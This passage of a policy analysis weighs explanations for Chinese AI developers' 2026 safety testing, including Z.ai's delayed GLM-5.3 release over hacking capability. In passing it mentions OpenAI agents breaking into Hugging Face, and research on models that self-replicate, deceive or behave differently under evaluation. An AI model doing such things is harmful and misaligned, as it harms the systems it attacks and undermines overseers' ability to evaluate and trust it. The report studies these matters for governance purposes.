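Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group noticed that safety had moved up in Xi's speeches, where it had usually come near the end or received a brief mention. She argued that officials saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged. As the models approach the frontier, in her view, China has more reason to show foreign audiences that it shares their concerns, particularly in markets where it hopes to sell. Her argument concerns the government's incentives more than the companies'. She left open whether action would follow, noting that China still placed only modest requirements on the models.

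Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a policy research firm, expected the speech to lead to more capability testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may release. By November the ministries had proposed export controls that would imply some tests, but no general duty to test before release was known. Even if such a duty comes, the speech may not be the cause. On 29 June, Premier Li Qiang chaired a cabinet meeting that called for better rules on testing and certification. Trivium China's *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026), published on 1 July, concluded that Beijing was preparing to control model releases. Xi spoke more than two weeks later.

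Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies doubted that Chinese leaders mean the same thing by "control" as foreign safety researchers do. "Controllability", a long-standing theme of Chinese AI policy, can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A company that wanted to please the leadership could therefore respond by moving to Chinese chips, which would not affect whether its model resists shutdown. She thought "loss of control" in the speech probably did refer to AI systems going wrong, but saw no clear sign that leaders worry about models developing aims of their own. Labenz was more willing to take the phrase at face value. He accepted that social control is one of the party's aims, but thought it did not fully explain the speech.

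None of these witnesses describes a company that started testing for catastrophic risks because of a Chinese statement. Samm Sacks, who attended the conference, comes closest. She wrote in the same discussion that officials' speeches give guidance that companies interpret and may benefit from following. This supports the idea that companies seek favour, but she gives no example involving a safety test.

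### The rivals and what each predicts

**The Seoul process.** None of the Chinese signatories had published a risk framework by the Paris summit of February 2025, which suggests that the Seoul commitments were not the main cause of the change in behaviour. Labenz suggests that the companies came to regard safety standards as the government's job and might have thought it presumptuous to publish their own. The Seoul text did shape the wording of the AIIA pledge, so it influenced the companies' promises more than their actions.

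One explanation is that companies acted because their models had become dangerous. If so, they should have acted soon after their own tests showed a jump in capability, and concentrated on the risk that increased. This explanation also accounts for earlier inaction. Labenz compares some Chinese start-ups to Meta a few years ago, when it could reason that American rivals had offered similar abilities for about a year without a disaster. That argument weakens as Chinese models catch up. The *Lawfare* article cites a joint American and British evaluation that put Kimi K3 roughly level with the best American models of six months earlier. In Sixth Tone's *At World AI Forum, Four Signs China's AI Industry Is Growing Up*, Brian Tse, head of Concordia AI, reported more discussion in China of cybersecurity and of the risks that frontier models pose to critical infrastructure.

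**Foreign customers and European law.** Graylin found that text chatbots earn little in China and that the laboratories earn a growing share of their revenue abroad. Companies under this kind of pressure would be likely to publish in English, answer buyers' questions and disclose more if they sell more abroad. The European Union's AI Act gives them another reason to change, because it requires developers who offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to test them and reduce systemic risks. This applies wherever the developer is based and includes open-weight models. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

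The Future of Life Institute observed that five American companies published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The three Chinese companies in its Index had published none by June 2026. They may have sent documents privately to European officials, or decided that enforcement against a Chinese company was unlikely. The law may have helped prompt the American companies to publish, but it had not led the Chinese companies to do so.

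**American pressure.** The United States can influence Chinese developers by punishing them, criticising them or setting an example. Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the White House was drafting plans to make other countries choose between American and Chinese AI. A developer that feared losing foreign markets this way would have reason to look responsible. So would companies on American trade blacklists, since Graylin's contacts asked for removal from those lists more often than for anything else. If American pressure explains the change, disclosures addressed to Americans should appear soon after American threats, and the fullest should come from companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, which are lobbying against their designations. But there is no sign so far that these two publish more about weapons risks than Z.ai does.

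**Domestic regulation.** Chinese regulators might have demanded more testing even if China had never made a statement abroad. By Labenz's account, they had already made companies with chatbots ready wait for about six months in 2023 while officials wrote standards, and large developers now speak to the CAC every week or even every day. If this explanation is right, we would expect companies to test what regulators ask about, in a form regulators want, and to publish little. Content-security testing fits that pattern very well. The GLM-5.3 delay fits it less well because no known rule required the delay, although Z.ai may have hoped to avoid a stricter rule.

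If Chinese researchers were the main cause of the change, their work should predate the company tests and use the same methods. Their output did grow early. According to Labenz, Concordia's database shows a couple of Chinese papers a month on frontier safety in 2023. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 a month over the six months to May 2024, before the Declaration. By mid-2026 the figure had reached 50 to 60. These researchers read foreign work closely. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* describes a Chinese policy report that cites a German study of ways to get round chatbots' safeguards. Concordia has also written a risk framework with three of Z.ai's staff. But most of the papers come from universities, and the people who read them at a company may have no say over its releases.

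### What came before and after each statement

The rise in research papers followed the Initiative of October 2023, but this timing does not clearly support positioning. ChatGPT had appeared less than a year before the Initiative and the Bletchley summit came two weeks after it, so either could also have contributed to the rise. Researchers also need months to finish a paper, so some of the work published that winter must have begun before Xi's announcement. The two counts may also define a safety paper differently.

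The Seoul summit came before the Declaration, and the AIIA pledge came after both, so the order of events does not show which of the two, if either, led to the pledge. The published Action Plan cannot have caused the Shanghai AI Lab's first tests, because they ended before it came out.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 without a known safety delay, then held back GLM-5.3 in August. These two events offer the best opportunity to compare dates, but too much happened between them for the timing to show which explanation is right.

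| Date in 2026 | Event | Explanation it could support |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | The United States blocks foreigners from using two Anthropic models | American pressure or example |
| 16 June | Z.ai releases GLM-5.2 | None; this is the starting point |
| Late June | American security specialists react to GLM-5.2's abilities | American pressure, dangerous capability |
| 29 June | China's cabinet calls for better AI testing and certification | Domestic regulation |
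| 7 July | Reuters reports that officials have discussed export limits with Chinese AI companies | Domestic regulation |
| Mid-July | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Dangerous capability |
| 17 July | Xi calls for measures against loss of control | International positioning |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 and delays its weights | None; this is the change to explain |

RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, describes the American restrictions of 12 June and the Chinese talks on exports. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security companies had found GLM-5.2 as good as leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws. In the same month, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported that intelligence leaders from five English-speaking countries expected AI to accelerate cyber threats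 within months.

American pressure, dangerous capability, domestic regulation and international positioning are therefore each consistent with the timing of at least one event. Xi's speech came four weeks before the delay and could have influenced it, but so could the cabinet meeting and the talks on exports. Z.ai must have trained much of the new model before Xi spoke, so the speech is more likely to have affected how the company released the model than what the company measured.

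The content of Z.ai's response is better evidence of its motives than the date. CAISI criticised GLM-5.2's safeguards on both cyberattacks and sensitive biological questions. If Z.ai had mainly wanted to answer American critics, it would have had reason to address both. But it published only cyber results and cited only cyber capability as its reason for waiting. Xi's speech does not explain this focus either, since he called for measures against loss of control and misuse in general.

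### Comparing the companies

If the state's wishes drove testing, the companies closest to the state should have started testing first. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab has published more catastrophic-risk results than any of the main developers, but evaluating models is part of its work, so its record is weak evidence of how state backing affects a commercial company. DeepSeek is a better case, since Graylin reports that the state now owns part of it and that investors expect the government to support it as a national champion. Yet none of its releases is known to have been delayed for safety reasons, and the Index gave it a lower overall grade than Z.ai or Alibaba.

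The explanation that companies are responding to foreign customers fits DeepSeek somewhat better. According to Graylin, DeepSeek has no conventional business model, so it has less need to reassure buyers. Z.ai sells through American cloud services and has published more than DeepSeek. But several developers that depend on foreign customers have no known catastrophic-risk tests, so a proper comparison would need each company's share of revenue from abroad.

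Signing pledges does not explain the differences between the companies well. Z.ai and MiniMax both signed the Seoul and AIIA commitments, but only Z.ai is known to have changed a release. Moonshot is not on the AIIA's list, but it restricted Kimi's help with hacking. Company size does not explain the differences well either. The clearest case of caution came from a start-up, although Labenz thought the big companies were more careful.

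The French company Mistral is a useful comparison because China's diplomacy gives it no reason to please Beijing, while European law applies to it directly. The Future of Life Institute gave both Mistral and DeepSeek failing grades for risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance, and a D- for sharing information. Neither the Chinese statements nor the European duties had produced a good record by June 2026. Both companies release open weights and have fewer resources than the American leaders. Labenz makes a similar point about the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic raise the average considerably and the other American developers look only slightly better than the Chinese ones.

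These comparisons can show that an explanation is weak, but they cover too few companies to confirm one. For example, Z.ai differs from DeepSeek in its ownership, its customers, its signing of the Seoul commitments and its willingness to answer surveys, and any of these might have affected its behaviour.

### Comparing the models

Comparing two models from the same company removes most of those differences. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 and the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash within days of each other, under the same government and after the same speech, but announced a safety delay only for GLM-5.3. Diplomacy, European law and American threats applied to both models, so none of them alone explains why Z.ai announced a delay for only one. Capability could explain it if Flash is worse at hacking.

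However, Z.ai has not published cyber scores for Flash, so that remains an assumption. TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reported that people had already been able to try Flash anonymously. That trial gave Z.ai a chance to notice problems while it still controlled the weights, so it may have served as a kind of waiting period, though Z.ai did not call it one. Z.ai may also have had a commercial reason to delay releasing the larger model's weights. That model is the more valuable product, and the delay gave Z.ai two weeks in which nobody else could host it.

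Comparing GLM-5.3 with earlier models gives clearer support to the explanation that developers became more cautious because their models became more capable. According to Z.ai's model card, GLM-5.2 completed 39 tasks on ExploitGym, which tests a model's ability to develop attacks, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed 70 and GLM-5.3 completed 130. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3, but neither company is known to have delayed the weaker models for safety reasons. Three models from two companies are a small sample, and the figures come from Z.ai, whose decision to delay they help to justify. Still, this is the pattern we would expect if developers become cautious once their models are dangerous enough.

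### Do safety publications cluster around WAIC?

If companies or institutes publish safety work to support China's diplomacy, they should publish more of it around WAIC, which AI Under Heaven called a "shopfront" for foreign audiences. If publications were spread evenly over the year, about 8% would fall in the four weeks that begin on the conference's opening day.

The archive of Concordia AI's newsletter lists 12 posts between 22 May and 29 October 2026. The window runs from 17 July, when the conference opened, to 13 August. Four posts fall inside it, dated 17 July, 28 July, 11 August and 12 August. That is 33% of the posts, more than four times the expected 8%. If each post had an 8% chance of landing in the window, four or more would do so in only about one in 100 such lists.

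Most of this apparent clustering comes from the way the list was made. It covers 23 weeks, not a whole year, and the window takes up four of them (17%), so we should expect two posts in the window, not one. With that correction, four or more posts would fall in the window by chance in about one list in seven.

Three of the posts were also about the conference itself. One invited readers to Concordia's own forum there, another reported on the conference, and a third summarised the forum. People who write about Chinese AI will naturally cover its largest event. Without those three posts, one of the remaining nine (11%) falls in the window, slightly below the expected 17%. Excluding them may overcorrect, because posts about other events, such as the summit between Xi and Trump, are still counted.

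A small change to the window also changes the result. Concordia published its annual report on 14 July, three days before the window opens, and clearly had the conference in mind. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, the day after the window closes. Someone looking for clustering could widen the window by a few days and count both.

Labenz's programme notes date eight Chinese safety papers by month, from December 2024 to April 2026, on subjects such as self-replication, deception and models that behave differently under evaluation. None appeared in July or August. This is only weak evidence against clustering around WAIC, because a list of eight would contain no paper from the window about half the time even if papers were spread evenly. Labenz also chose the papers because they resembled Western work, not to represent the whole field. Researchers often post papers around academic conference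 deadlines, several of which fall in May and September, so the timing of papers may have little to do with WAIC.

Reports can cluster around a conference without any diplomatic motive, because people finish them in time for an event where they will have an audience. Concordia AI described the 2025 conference as a hub for workshops, policy dialogues and side events, which give institutes a reason to have something ready. China's regulators follow a different calendar. TC260 published all three versions of its safety framework in September, and MLex's *China updates AI safety framework to refine risk controls* (2025) reports that the second came out during National Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event.

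Neither list shows what companies did. A better test would start with every model the eight main developers have released since 2022 and record whether each came with results on weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Companies also like to launch models at WAIC, so the test should compare the share of launches that came with results, not the number of reports. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies launched ten models in the four weeks around the conference and published risk results for two of them, then launched 40 over the rest of the year and published results for eight. Those four weeks would account for 20% of the year's reports but only 8% of the year, even though companies reported on one model in five in both periods.

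### How each explanation fares

The table applies the hoop and smoking-gun tests to each explanation.

| Explanation | Hoop test | Nearest thing to a smoking gun | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| International positioning | Did companies act after the statement? Yes for GLM-5.3; no for the Shanghai AI Lab's first tests and the Action Plan | None known; Z.ai did not cite the statements | Possible contributor, unlikely to be the main cause |
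| Seoul process | Did the Chinese signatories publish frameworks on time? No | Shared wording in the AIIA pledge | Explains promises, not tests |
| Dangerous capability | Did Z.ai know of the jump before it delayed the weights? Yes | Z.ai gave it as the reason | Best explanation of the GLM-5.3 delay |
| Foreign customers | Do the companies that disclose more sell abroad? Z.ai does | No known contract or request for test results | Plausible, with little direct evidence |
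| European Union duties | Did Chinese frameworks appear as deadlines approached? Not at the three companies in the Index | No known filing or public reference to the law | Weak so far |
| American pressure | Did threats and criticism come before the delay? Yes | None known; Z.ai answered on cyber but not biology | May have affected timing or presentation |
| Domestic regulation | Were regulators moving towards testing before August 2026? Yes | Officials met Z.ai in July, but to discuss foreign access | Main cause of content tests, possible contributor to the delay |
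| Chinese researchers | Did the research come before the company's action? Yes | Z.ai staff helped write a risk framework | May explain methods better than release decisions |
| Positioning combined with capability | Did both come before the delay? Yes | None known | Possible, but hard to tell from capability alone |

Capability is the only explanation with direct evidence about a release, though that evidence is imperfect. Companies have good reason to give flattering explanations, and claiming that a model is too good at hacking flatters the engineers who built it. But Z.ai's scores support the claim, and evaluators can now check them because the model's weights are public.

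Model capabilities explain much less about how companies handled biological risks. Several Chinese models did well on tests of dangerous biological knowledge in 2025, yet their developers are not known to have delayed or restricted them. A dangerous ability alone may not be enough to make a company act. Customers pay for hacking skill, and the July break-in had just shown what AI agents could do with it, whereas there was no market for dangerous biological knowledge and no recent incident to draw attention to the risk.

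The combined explanation deserves attention despite the lack of direct evidence. Labenz heard that some people in China regard AI safety as a Western scheme to slow the country down, although nobody he met expressed this view. In a company where some managers believed this, an engineer who proposed delaying a release might have seemed to be giving in to foreigners. After Xi called for measures against loss of control, the same engineer could present the delay as something the leadership wanted. The speech could have made caution easier to defend, though it would not have been an order to test the model or the reason it was dangerous.

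If this is what happened, a dangerous model finished before the speech would have been released without delay. No Chinese model allows that comparison, because GLM-5.2 came before the speech but was much weaker at building attacks, and GLM-5.3 was strong but came after it. Open-weight developers in other countries could provide some evidence. If one of them found a similar jump in its model's hacking skill and held back the weights, even though its government had said nothing about loss of control, capability alone would be enough to explain what Z.ai did. If several released such models without delay, Xi's speech would look more important.
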